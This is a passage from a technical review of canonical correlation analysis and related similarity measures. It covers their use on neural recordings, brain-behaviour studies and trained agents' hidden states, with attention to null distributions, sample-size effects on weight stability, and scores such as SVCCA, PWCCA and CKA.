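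Safaie and colleagues included a control that shuffled the targets and took random stretches of the recording. This control is easy to exceed because it removes both the target and the timing of the movement. In a more informative experiment, they trained recurrent networks to produce the monkeys' reaches and added a penalty, $\alpha\sum_{i=1}^4 c_i^2$, on the first four canonical correlations $c_i$ with a previously trained network. The penalised networks reached just as accurately, but higher penalties made their activity align less well with that of the earlier network. Networks can therefore behave similarly without having similar activity.

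Safaie and colleagues conclude from this that alignment between animals probably reflects species-wide constraints on brain circuits. However, the networks without the penalty aligned better than the penalised ones. The unpenalised networks started from different random weights and had no evolutionary history, but they shared an architecture and a training method. Alignment can therefore arise from learning the same task in a similar way, which is also the most likely explanation when two agents trained from different random seeds align.

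### What a successful alignment leaves open

In *Transformations of the spatial activity manifold convey aversive information in CA3*, Miguel-López, Nikbahkt and colleagues (2026) recorded from the hippocampus of mice running on a circular belt and aligned the sessions with a version of CCA for more than two datasets. After alignment, a decoder trained on one session could predict the mouse's position in another. When the researchers shifted each session by a random amount of time, its accuracy fell to chance, so the alignment depended on a consistent relation between neural activity and position.

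They then simulated sessions with known activity shapes. Two similar rings aligned almost perfectly, but a twisted ring and a periodic spiral aligned about as well, probably because both contain linear combinations that follow the sine and cosine of position, which are enough for CCA to align them. Alignment failed only when noise dominated or when the activity had a shape that represented an incompatible task, such as a double ring. The authors conclude that success in this task requires an accurate representation of position in each session, but that the representations can otherwise differ considerably.

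*Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* (2025) makes a similarly modest claim about the reaching results. In both monkeys, activity for a reach at 0 degrees was closer to activity for a reach at 45 degrees than to activity for one at 180 degrees. Alignment shows that the relations among the movements are similar in the two brains, but not that the brains compute the movements by the same steps.

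More flexible alignment methods can also create agreement. In simulations with known structure, *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) found that the measured agreement between artificial subjects could exceed the structure they shared. In one case, an agreement of 0.837 would have been mistaken for a success. Reporting in-sample canonical correlations carries a similar risk, although the paper used a different measure.

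There is also evidence that alignment can detect differences in how animals solve a task. In *Preservation of neural dynamics across individuals during cognitive tasks* (2025), some monkeys seemed to solve a memory task by retaining what they had seen and others by preparing what they would do. Alignment between monkeys was weaker when their strategies seemed to differ. This is hard to explain if CCA aligns any two animals that do the same task. However, the simulations with rings and spirals show that CCA cannot detect some differences.

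### Null distributions that keep the time structure

A valid null distribution for an agent's recordings has to break the relation between activations and task variables while leaving each of them as slow as it was. The researcher refits CCA to every artificial dataset, as in an ordinary permutation test. The main options are:

| Method | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shift | The order of steps in each series, except at one join | The pairing of simultaneous steps, and the time since the episode began |
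| Shuffling whole episodes | Everything within an episode, including trends from start to finish | The pairing of activations with variables from the same episode |
| Variables from other or newly generated episodes | The same, if the new episodes start at the same point | The same pairing, without reusing a fixed set of episodes |
| Surrogates with matched covariances | Average levels and the chosen covariances | All other structure, including sudden jumps |

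A circular shift moves the whole series of task variables forward by $d$ steps and returns the steps that fall off the end to the beginning. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) used circular shifts to compare models of electrical brain activity, and took the highest agreement over all pairs of layers in both the real and the shifted data. This accounts for picking the best pair of layers, and the same precaution applies to anyone who runs CCA on several layers of an agent and reports the highest result.

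Circular shifting assumes that every shifted version of a series was as likely as the series itself. This rarely holds, and the method gave many false positives in Harris's simulations. If a series ends at a different level from where it started, shifting it creates a jump, which makes the shifted data harder to predict than the real data. Randomising the phases of a series' frequency components, another common way to make surrogates, failed for a related reason. It forces the end of the series to meet the beginning.

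Sliding without wrapping around works better. The researcher keeps a central stretch of the task variables, slides a window of the same length along the activations, and refits at each position. With shifts of up to 19 steps either way, Harris counted a relation as significant only if the unshifted window gave the closest fit of the 39. False positives were 2.7 and 2.9 per cent in his two scenarios with unrelated data. The guarantee on false positives requires one of the two series to be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time.

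Many episodes violate that condition, but shuffling whole episodes does not require it. For example, a Breakout network might track only elapsed time. Shuffling would pair its activations 200 steps into one game with the brick count 200 steps into another, and the two would correlate about as highly as in the original data. The test would correctly find no evidence that the network tracks bricks. After a circular shift, however, the network's time signal and the brick count would no longer rise together, so the original correlation would look significant.

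Harris calls this the session permutation method, and it gave the expected rate of false positives in his simulations. It needs at least five episodes, because four can be ordered in only 24 ways and the p-value cannot fall below 0.04. For CCA on an agent, many more are desirable. Episodes of different lengths also need trimming or matching by length. A third variable that differs between episodes can still cause a false positive. For example, if a researcher pools episodes from early and late in training, both the activations and the agent's success will change with training, and the correct pairing will correlate more strongly than the shuffled ones for that reason alone.

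Researchers who control the task can generate new values for its variables. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), mice had to judge which side a stimulus was more likely to appear on, and that side changed between blocks of trials. The researchers used the same random rules to generate 1,000 "pseudosessions" that the mice never experienced. They then tried to predict each one from the real neural activity and compared the results with those for the real session.

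In a simulated environment, a researcher can easily test whether a hidden state encodes the colour of a signal by redrawing the colours thousands of times by the environment's own rule. The method is valid only for variables that the agent does not influence. Ball velocity depends on where the agent put its paddle, so the researcher needs real episodes for it, though running the agent again takes little compute.

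How the researcher takes these variables from other episodes can affect the risk of false positives. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) joined the behavioural variables from all sessions end to end and cut out random stretches as long as one session. This preserves autocorrelation but not the time since the session began, so a trend common to all sessions can still produce a false positive. Pairing episodes from their first step avoids this problem. Very slow signals remain difficult either way. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) recommends pairing brain responses with other real stretches of a stimulus, but notes that even this gave spurious correlations for blood-flow measurements, which respond over many seconds.

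Partial CCA needs a different test. Suppose the question is whether the hidden state encodes a signal beyond what the agent's location already implies. The signal affects the route, so swapping signals between episodes would also break the link between signal and location. Harris proposes comparing episodes in pairs. With $X_i$ for the signal, $Y_i$ for the activations and $P_{ij}$ for an operation that removes everything linearly predictable from the locations in either episode, he computes

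$$G_i = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \left[r(X_i;\,P_{ij}Y_i) - r(X_j;\,P_{ij}Y_i)\right],$$

where $r$ is any measure of association and $N$ is the number of episodes. If the signal adds nothing, the $G_i$ average 0 over repeated experiments, and an ordinary t-test can check this as long as their distribution is roughly symmetric.

### Splitting by episode

Testing on held-out data does not guard against spurious correlations if the researcher assigns single time steps at random to training and test sets. A test step then has training steps immediately before and after it, with almost the same activations and task variables. In Harris's simulations of unrelated signals, predictions that used the neurons were more accurate than predictions without them in every case.

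Dividing each recording into continuous blocks helped, but the neurons still appeared to predict the drifting variable in 92 per cent of simulations and a variable that switched between two values in 54 per cent. Training only on earlier blocks and testing on later ones reduced these rates to 61 per cent for the drifting variable and 1 per cent for the switching one. A slow drift can continue in the same direction from the training blocks into the test block, so a chance relation may hold in both.

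Harris defines a correlation between time series as a relation that recurs when researchers repeat the whole experiment. For a trained agent, the natural way to repeat the experiment is to run another episode with a new random seed, so the researcher assigns each whole episode to either the training set or the test set. Weights fitted on the training episodes can be applied to the test episodes because the agent's hidden units are the same in every episode. Neuroscientists often cannot apply one session's weights to another because they lose track of the neurons in between.

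An episode is a suitable unit for splitting the data only if the hidden state resets when the episode ends. The maze agents kept their hidden state when they returned to the start, so all attempts at one maze belong on the same side of the split. The uncertainty of the result also depends on the number of test episodes, so 50,000 time steps from five games count as only five repetitions. The researcher can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing test episodes at random with replacement and recomputing the held-out correlation each time. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026), which used PCA and CCA to compare artificial networks with monkey recordings, resampled whole recording sessions 10,000 times in this way.

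## Brain scans and questionnaires: unstable weights in small samples

CCA can find different weights from one sample to the next even when two sets of measurements are truly related. Identifying which variables are responsible for a relation usually takes more data than detecting that it exists. The best evidence comes from research that relates brain scans to questionnaires or test scores. Each data point there is a different person, so slow signals within a recording cause no trouble, and some datasets are large enough to split in half and compare the results.

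### Four subtypes of depression

Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, looked for biological subtypes in 220 patients with depression. From each patient's resting-state scan, they computed the correlation over time between the activity of every pair of 258 brain regions, which gave about 33,000 connectivity values. They kept only the values that correlated with at least one of 17 symptoms, then ran CCA on those values and the symptoms. The two leading modes had squared correlations of 0.91 and 0.95, or correlations of about 0.95 and 0.97. One mode involved loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and the other involved anxiety and insomnia. The researchers then clustered the patients by their connectivity sums on these two modes and found four groups, which they called biotypes.

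The biotypes appeared medically useful. Magnetic stimulation of the brain helped 33 of the 40 patients in one biotype, but only 4 of the 16 in another.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, learned from the original team that it had used just under 180 connectivity values in the CCA. By the Wachter law, unrelated data with 178 variables in one set, 17 in the other and 220 samples would give a largest correlation of about 0.98. The original correlations are no higher than that, so they are not evidence of a relation. The selection step raises the chance level further, because some of the 33,000 values will correlate with a symptom by accident, and the procedure keeps those.

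Dinga and colleagues repeated the procedure on 187 people with depression, an anxiety disorder or both. They selected 150 of 37,675 connectivity values and matched the 17 symptoms as closely as their questionnaire allowed. The first two in-sample correlations were 0.99 and 0.97. A standard significance formula that ignores the selection step gave p-values below 0.0001. When they repeated the selection within each shuffle of a permutation test, the p-values were 0.64 and 0.99. When they selected connectivity values using only the training data, the held-out correlations were 0.07 and −0.07.

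The loadings were also unstable, changing dramatically when just one of the 187 people was left out. The clustering scores were highest for three groups, but samples from a single Gaussian distribution, which has no groups, often scored just as high (p = 0.45 on one score and 0.19 on another).

This was not an exact replication. The original patients had treatment-resistant depression and were in a current episode, whereas 18 per cent of the new sample were in remission. The two teams also processed their scans differently. In the original study, a classifier assigned held-out patients to biotypes from their scans, and these patients had symptoms similar to those of the original members. Dinga and colleagues accept this as indirect evidence that connectivity and symptoms are related. It doesn't show that the relation takes the form of these two modes, or that patients fall into four types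 instead of varying continuously. Drysdale and colleagues urged caution and called the four biotypes an initial solution.

*Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* (Vieira, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies that used CCA or partial least squares. Most were at risk of bias because they had few samples per variable, tested the result only on the data used to fit the model, or both.

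### Simulations with a known answer

The true weights are unknown in real data, so researchers can measure how much estimates disagree but not how wrong they are. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, therefore simulated data. They chose the variances within each set of variables and the true weights of a single mode, set its true correlation at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and drew samples from the resulting normal distribution. They typically used 25 choices of weights and 100 datasets for each. They measured weight error as 1 minus the absolute cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors.

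Studies of brain and behaviour typically have about 5 samples per feature, counting features in both sets. At that size, simulated studies often missed a relation that existed. In-sample correlations were too high, and held-out correlations were too low by a similar amount, so the midpoint between the two may be a better rough estimate than either. This does not hold in very small samples, where the in-sample correlation approaches 1 whatever the true correlation is.

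The weight estimates were worse. Helmer and colleagues compared CCA weights from repeated small samples, with 100 features in each set and a true correlation of 0.3, and found an average cosine similarity near 0. Two teams studying the same population could therefore report unrelated weights. A study would need about 50 samples per feature to detect a correlation of 0.3 with 90 per cent probability and keep every error below 10 per cent. Even a 10 per cent weight error corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees between the estimated and true weights.

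They then tested two real datasets, reducing brain and behavioural measures to 100 principal components each. The Human Connectome Project provided scans of brain activity from 948 people, and UK Biobank provided scans from 20,000. Permutation tests found a significant relation in both. In the smaller dataset, however, CCA weights from separate groups of people still differed, and the in-sample correlation stayed well above the held-out one. In UK Biobank, the weights became almost identical as the groups grew, and both correlations converged to about 0.5. The smaller dataset was therefore enough to detect a relation between brain and behaviour, but not to identify which features relate them.

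Helmer and colleagues also collected 100 CCA results from 31 publications. The number of samples per feature alone accounted for 83 per cent of the variance in the reported correlations, although the studies used different scans, questionnaires and populations. Most of the results were compatible with true correlations anywhere from 0 to about 0.5.

### Why partial least squares can be stable and wrong

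Partial least squares gave weights that agreed fairly well across small samples in the same simulations, yet were far from the true weights. The reason is that it maximises covariance. If two unrelated directions have standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, their covariance in a sample of $n$ scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose the first principal component of each set has a standard deviation of 3, and the two components are unrelated. The true mode lies along other directions, with a standard deviation of 1 on each side and a correlation of 0.3, so its covariance is 0.3. With 100 samples, the accidental covariance between the two first components is typically around $9/10 = 0.9$, three times the true mode's covariance. It falls to 0.3 only at 900 samples. With fewer, partial least squares will often give weights close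 to the first principal components. In a new set of samples, the accidental covariance will differ and may change sign, but the weights will usually be close to the same two components because those vary most.

CCA rescales all directions to equal variance, so chance correlations are equally large in every direction, and the strongest one differs from sample to sample. The weights therefore differ visibly between samples, which at least alerts the researcher that they are unstable. Helmer and colleagues found that partial least squares weights resembled the first principal component much more than CCA weights did, in both the simulations and the real datasets.

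In small samples, CCA loadings also resembled the dominant principal components, because computing them multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{xx}$, which amplifies high-variance directions. For example, 128 hidden units might have equal variance, with 90 per cent of the total in the first principal component and the rest spread evenly across the others. Fitting CCA twice to unrelated data would then give two sets of loadings with an average absolute cosine of about 0.61, even though both sets of weights are noise. Researchers should therefore compare the observed agreement between loadings with the agreement they get from shuffled data.

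### A significant result in nine thousand children

Even with many samples per feature, the weights may not be readable if the relation is weak. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* (Nakua, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 9,000 American children aged 9 to 11. It related the thickness of 68 cortical regions first to symptom scores from a parent questionnaire, and then to the children's results on cognitive tests. Both analyses had more than 110 samples per feature, and the first mode was significant at p < 0.001 in both.

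They tested the weights, which the article calls loadings, by splitting the children at random into two halves, running CCA on each half, and correlating the two sets of weights. They repeated this 10,000 times. The chance levels, implied true correlations and detection thresholds in the table below come from the Wachter law and the formulas of Bao and colleagues.

| | Symptom scores | Cognitive tests |
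|---|---|---|
| Children | 9,191 | 9,034 |
| Behavioural variables | 11 | 7 |
| First in-sample correlation | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Largest chance correlation | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Implied true correlation | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Detection threshold in half the sample | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Agreement of first-mode weights between halves | not reliably above 0 | about 0.6 to 0.8 |

The symptom correlation barely exceeds chance in the full sample. In half the sample, the implied true correlation is close to the threshold below which noise hides it completely, so the weights were very unlikely to agree. The cognitive correlation is well above that threshold even in half the sample. The theory accounts for both outcomes, although its estimate of 0.08 is sensitive to rounding in the reported 0.13.

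Partial least squares gave results similar to those of CCA for the cognitive tests, but not for the symptoms. There, CCA gave most weight to social problems and a region of the temporal lobe, whereas partial least squares emphasised aggressive behaviour and a region of the frontal lobe. Either result could have seemed plausible to an author who had used only one method.

Nakua and colleagues also analysed the 1,016 children with the most symptoms. The first canonical correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.33, but the chance level for 1,016 samples is about 0.36, and the result was neither significant nor reproducible. The increase is therefore not good evidence that the relation is stronger in children with more severe problems.

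### Why no fixed sample size is enough

Stronger relations need fewer samples to estimate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, repeatedly divided 936 healthy adults into two groups of 468. They reduced the personal and behavioural measures to 50 principal components and varied the number of brain components from 50 to 450. With 50 brain components, the first canonical correlation for brain volume was about 0.89. The correlation rose to 1 as they added components, but the agreement between the two groups' loadings collapsed at about 400 components. Choosing the number of components with the highest in-sample correlation would therefore have produced the least reliable weights.

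Sex, height and weight dominated the first mode and were the main reason the loadings had been fairly stable up to that point. When Yang and colleagues removed these three variables, the correlation at 50 components fell to about 0.65. The most stable mode may therefore reflect something obvious, such as larger people having larger brains. In an agent, it could reflect elapsed time in an episode, which would give stable weights but no information about the variable of interest.

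Newer results from UK Biobank are more optimistic about small samples. Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, used 162 white-matter measures and 43 cognitive measures from 40,514 people. In samples of 50 people, the average in-sample correlation was 1.00 and the average held-out correlation was −0.03. The order of the strongest loadings was stable from about 500 people onwards, although the in-sample correlation remained inflated until the sample exceeded 1,000. A held-out correlation of 0.24 required 487 participants with a history of psychoactive substance use, compared with 1,116 healthy participants.

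Five hundred people is only 2.4 per feature, while Helmer and colleagues recommend 50 for a true correlation of 0.3. Part of the difference arises because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues averaged the loadings over 100 repeated models at each sample size, which removes much of the noise that one study of 500 people would face. They also looked at which loadings were strongest, which is easier to establish than loadings with an error below 10 per cent. White-matter measures are also probably highly correlated with one another, and Helmer and colleagues found that loadings are more stable when a few components account for most of the variance.

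Psychiatric data can also yield loadings that replicate. *Linked dimensions of psychopathology and connectivity in functional brain networks* used sparse CCA, a version that sets many weights to zero, and repeated the analysis in an independent sample of 336 people. The symptom loadings from the two samples correlated at 0.85 for psychosis, 0.73 for disruptive behaviour, 0.59 for fear and 0.23 for mood. Researchers should report replication separately for each mode, because one mode can replicate while another in the same analysis largely fails to.

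### From people to hidden units

Trained agents avoid some of these difficulties. Activations contain no measurement error, and a researcher can easily run thousands more episodes. The correlations are also often much higher than in studies of people. For a true correlation of 0.3, 50 samples per feature would mean about 28,000 independent routes for 128 units and 441 pixels. The leading correlations in the maze studies were above 0.7, and the number of samples required falls steeply as the correlation rises. However, time steps from the same episode are not independent, so each adds less information than a separate person does in a human study.

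Strong correlations among hidden units still make the weights hard to interpret. Suppose two units have variance 1 and correlate at 0.99. Their sum and difference, each scaled so that its weight vector has length 1, have variances of 1.99 and 0.01. The error of a fitted weight along a direction is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the variance in that direction, so it is about 14 times larger along the difference. One sample might give weights of 3 and −2 and another 0 and 1, although the canonical sums are almost the same. Neighbouring pixels in a route picture cause the same problem on the task side.

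The problem with preselection also applies to trained agents, so a researcher who keeps only the units most correlated with the task variables has to repeat that selection in every permutation and every training split.

Replication means something different for agents than for people. Brain region 12 is roughly the same region in two people, but hidden unit 12 has no fixed role across two networks trained from different random seeds. Splitting one agent's episodes can show whether the CCA weights are reliable for that agent, but not whether another agent would learn the same code. The task variables are the same for every agent, so a researcher can compare the loadings of ball velocity or individual pixels across agents.

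### Checking the weights

The most direct check is to divide the independent episodes into two halves, run the entire procedure on each, and repeat this with many random divisions. Because each run uses only half the data, the test somewhat understates the stability of the full analysis. Bootstrapping, which draws episodes with replacement, keeps the full number of episodes but tends to be more lenient because the resampled datasets share many of them. Leaving out a single episode is more lenient still, so failing that test is serious, as in the depression study, but passing it is only weak evidence of stability.

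If the procedure includes PCA, the weights have to be converted back to the original units before comparison, since component 7 in one half may be a different direction from component 7 in the other. For two weight vectors $a$ and $a'$, the similarity is

$$\frac{|a^\top a'|}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a'\rVert}.$$

The absolute value is necessary because the sign of a mode is arbitrary. Comparing whole vectors this way is better than checking whether the same five units top both lists. Reporting the loadings alongside the weights shows how strongly each unit correlates with the canonical sum, and applying both sets of weights to the same fresh episodes shows whether the sums agree. If the sums agree but the weights do not, the sum is a reliable summary of the hidden state, but the individual weights are not reliable enough to interpret.

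Modes with similar correlations can mix from one fit to the next, so the researcher compares the subspaces they span. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one subspace, and the columns of $Q'$ are the same for the other, the singular values of $Q^\top Q'$ are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. Even two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 30-dimensional space overlap, with an average squared cosine of one third.

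Agreement between refits cannot reveal a bias that affects all of them, such as the pull towards the first principal component. For that, one needs a simulation with a known answer, matched to the data in hand:

1. Estimate $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ from the real data, choose weights $a$ and $b$ that give sums of variance 1, and choose a true correlation $\rho$.
2. Set the covariance between the two sets to $\Sigma_{xy} = \rho\,\Sigma_{xx}\,a\,b^\top\Sigma_{yy}$, which makes the chosen pair the only true mode.
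3. Draw as many samples as the real study has independent ones, run the full procedure, and record the in-sample correlation and the angles between the estimated and true weights.
4. Repeat this for many datasets and for values of $\rho$ from 0 to nearly 1.

The researcher then keeps the simulated datasets whose in-sample correlation matches that of the real data and measures their weight errors. Helmer and colleagues used this method to estimate errors in published studies. Their free Python package, gemmr, generates such data and calculates the required sample size.

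A researcher can test CCA on an agent's real hidden-state activations $X$, which have jumps and slow drifts that normally distributed samples do not reproduce. The test uses an artificial task variable, $y = \rho\,Xa + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$, where $a$ is a chosen set of weights, $Xa$ has variance 1, and $e$ is a real task variable from unrelated episodes, also scaled to variance 1. If CCA cannot recover $a$ from $X$ and $y$, the weights it gives for a real variable with a similar correlation to the activations are not reliable either.

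## Comparing whole networks: SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA

Two agents trained from different random seeds have no matching units, so researchers cannot compare them unit by unit. CCA avoids this problem because it needs only matching samples. Researchers feed both networks the same inputs. $X$ holds the activations of the first network's $p$ units, and $Y$ holds those of the second network's $q$ units instead of the task variables. Neuroscientists align recordings from two animals in the same way.

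Machine-learning researchers usually condense the correlations into a single similarity score. The simplest score is mean CCA, the average over all $c = \min(p, q)$ modes:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{k=1}^{c}\rho_k.$$

Averaging the canonical correlations gives the same weight to a mode that dominates both networks as to one that is barely present in either. Most later scores are attempts to correct this.

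### SVCCA and PWCCA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with three layers. Layer A has 50 useful dimensions. Layer B has the same 50 plus 150 dimensions of noise, and layer C has the same 50 plus 150 other useful dimensions. The canonical correlations between A and B are the same as those between A and C, although A captures everything useful in B and only part of what is useful in C.

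Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), applies a singular value decomposition to each layer and keeps enough directions to account for 99 per cent of the variance. It then runs CCA on those directions and averages the correlations. The 2026 maze study used the same sequence of PCA followed by CCA. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare layers during training with their final state, and found that the layers nearest the input generally settled first.

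SVCCA still counts every retained mode equally. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The network probably did not need those modes. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) therefore gives each mode a weight:

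$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\,\rho_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k}, \qquad \alpha_k = \sum_j \left|h_k^\top x_j\right|,$$

where $h_k$ is the first network's canonical sum for mode $k$, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ holds the activations of its unit $j$. Each term is proportional to the covariance between a unit and the canonical sum, so a mode counts for more if many units load on it strongly. The weights come from only one of the networks, so swapping the two can change the score.

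Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on artificial networks of 200 units. The networks shared some signal dimensions, and the remaining dimensions held weak noise that differed between networks. As the share of signal dimensions fell, mean CCA increasingly underestimated the similarity, while PWCCA changed little and SVCCA fell between the two.

### Linear CKA and Procrustes alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares samples before it compares networks. The matrix $XX^\top$ records how similar each pair of samples is in the first network, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. Linear CKA measures how well the two matrices agree. With centred columns, it can be written as

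$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the principal components of the two networks, each scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are proportional to their variances. Without the factors $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, the sum in the numerator would be $\sum_k\rho_k^2$, the sum of the squared canonical correlations. Linear CKA is therefore a form of CCA in which each component counts in proportion to its variance.

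Procrustes alignment rotates or reflects one network's activations to bring them as close as possible to the other's:

$$d^2 = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this distance into a similarity, $1 - d/\lVert Y\rVert_F$, which is 1 for a perfect match and can be negative for a poor one.

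A small example shows how much the scores can disagree. Network A has two uncorrelated units, a strong one with a standard deviation of 10 and a weak one with a standard deviation of 1. Network B also has a strong and a weak unit. In the first case, only B's strong unit has the same signal as its counterpart in A, and in the second, only its weak unit does. In the third, B has both of A's signals, but with their standard deviations swapped.

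| Score | Differences that leave a perfect score | Strong unit shared | Faint unit shared | Both shared, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | Any such map between the retained directions | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PWCCA | Any invertible linear map | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
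| Procrustes | Rotation, reflection | 0.86 | −0.41 | −0.27 |

PWCCA gives a perfect score to the same pairs of representations as mean CCA. For partial matches, though, its value depends on the coordinates, so even a rotation can change it.

The SVCCA row depends on whether the method adds up variances or singular values. The strong unit has just over 99 per cent of the variance, so SVCCA drops the faint one. But the formula in Raghu and colleagues' appendix adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. The strong unit then accounts for only 91 per cent of the total, so SVCCA keeps both units and its scores become those of mean CCA.

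### Matching layers across training runs

A reasonable argument for ignoring invertible linear maps is that if a fully connected layer follows, its weights can undo any such map and keep the network's output the same. Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against ignoring these maps.

The first concerns layers with at least as many units as there are samples. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two $n \times p$ activation matrices of rank $n$, with $p \ge n$. We can add $p - n$ rows to each to make invertible square matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. The map $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible and satisfies $XA = Y$. A score that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore rate $X$ and $Y$ as equally similar to any third network. A recurrent agent with 128 units and thousands of independent samples has far too few units for this to happen. An agent that takes images as input may have enough, because a convolutional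 layer with 32 channels on a 20 by 20 grid has 12,800 units.

Their second argument is that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks trained from different seeds also develop similar large principal components, and a score that ignores variance discards this similarity.

They also proposed a test, for which they trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network to classify small photographs, each from a different random seed. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. With linear CKA, it was the layer at the same depth 99.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 11.1 per cent with PWCCA, 9.9 or 15.1 per cent with SVCCA, depending on whether they averaged the correlations or their squares, and only 1.4 per cent with mean CCA.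 Random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

The result made CKA the usual choice for comparing networks, but it does not show that CCA fails in general. Mean CCA did much worse than chance, so it must have been biased towards the wrong layers. The likely cause is width, since wider layers give CCA more weights to fit. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. All the layers in these networks had the same width, and every score did better than chance, with the mean squared canonical correlation among the best.

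### Recurrent networks with shared fixed points

The layer-matching test assumes that networks trained on the same task should look alike. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) examined this assumption for recurrent networks. The researchers trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, covering four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and 30 random seeds. The networks learned their tasks well, except for one combination of architecture and activation function that trained poorly on one task, which the researchers excluded from that task's results.

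One task was to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network has to keep outputting the value of the last pulse from each. SVCCA distances grouped the networks by architecture and by activation function, even though they all performed the same task. The networks probably grouped by activation function because one function cuts off negative values and the other compresses large ones, and a linear map cannot undo either change.

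The researchers then compared how the networks computed the answer. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the network's update leaves unchanged under a constant input $x^*$, so $h^* = F(h^*, x^*)$. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them, and from these the hidden state moves to one of the corners. To describe this arrangement without relying on its geometry, the researchers started the network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The resulting table of transition probabilities was very similar across architectures and activation functions.

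The second task, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, gave a similar result. The networks analysed had a single fixed point for each frequency, and the hidden state circled around it. The third task was to add up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other. The networks approximated a line of fixed points along which the running total moves. The arrangement of these points grouped by activation function but not strongly by architecture, so the networks shared only part of their structure.

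The method makes agreement more likely, because the researchers left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points (fewer than 10 per cent in the memory task) and the transition table is deliberately coarse. Even so, the study shows that a low SVCCA score is weak evidence that two networks solve a task differently.

A high score can also be misleading. On the third task, untrained networks sometimes had a higher average canonical correlation with trained networks than trained networks with different activation functions had with each other. An untrained network cannot do the task, but its hidden state still carries traces of the same inputs. The maze studies did not rule out this kind of passive memory.

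### Width, sample size and chance

Similarity scores, like single canonical correlations, have chance levels. Gröger and colleagues computed the scores for unrelated random data, varying the number of samples from 128 to 4,096 and the width from 128 to 2,048. CKA rose steadily with width at a fixed sample size. Mean CCA peaked where the width equalled the number of samples and then fell. PWCCA rose to its maximum and stayed there, while SVCCA hardly depended on width.

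The table gives approximate chance scores for two unrelated networks of equal width, compared on 1,024 samples, assuming independent units of equal variance.

| Width | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | PWCCA | SVCCA, 20 directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

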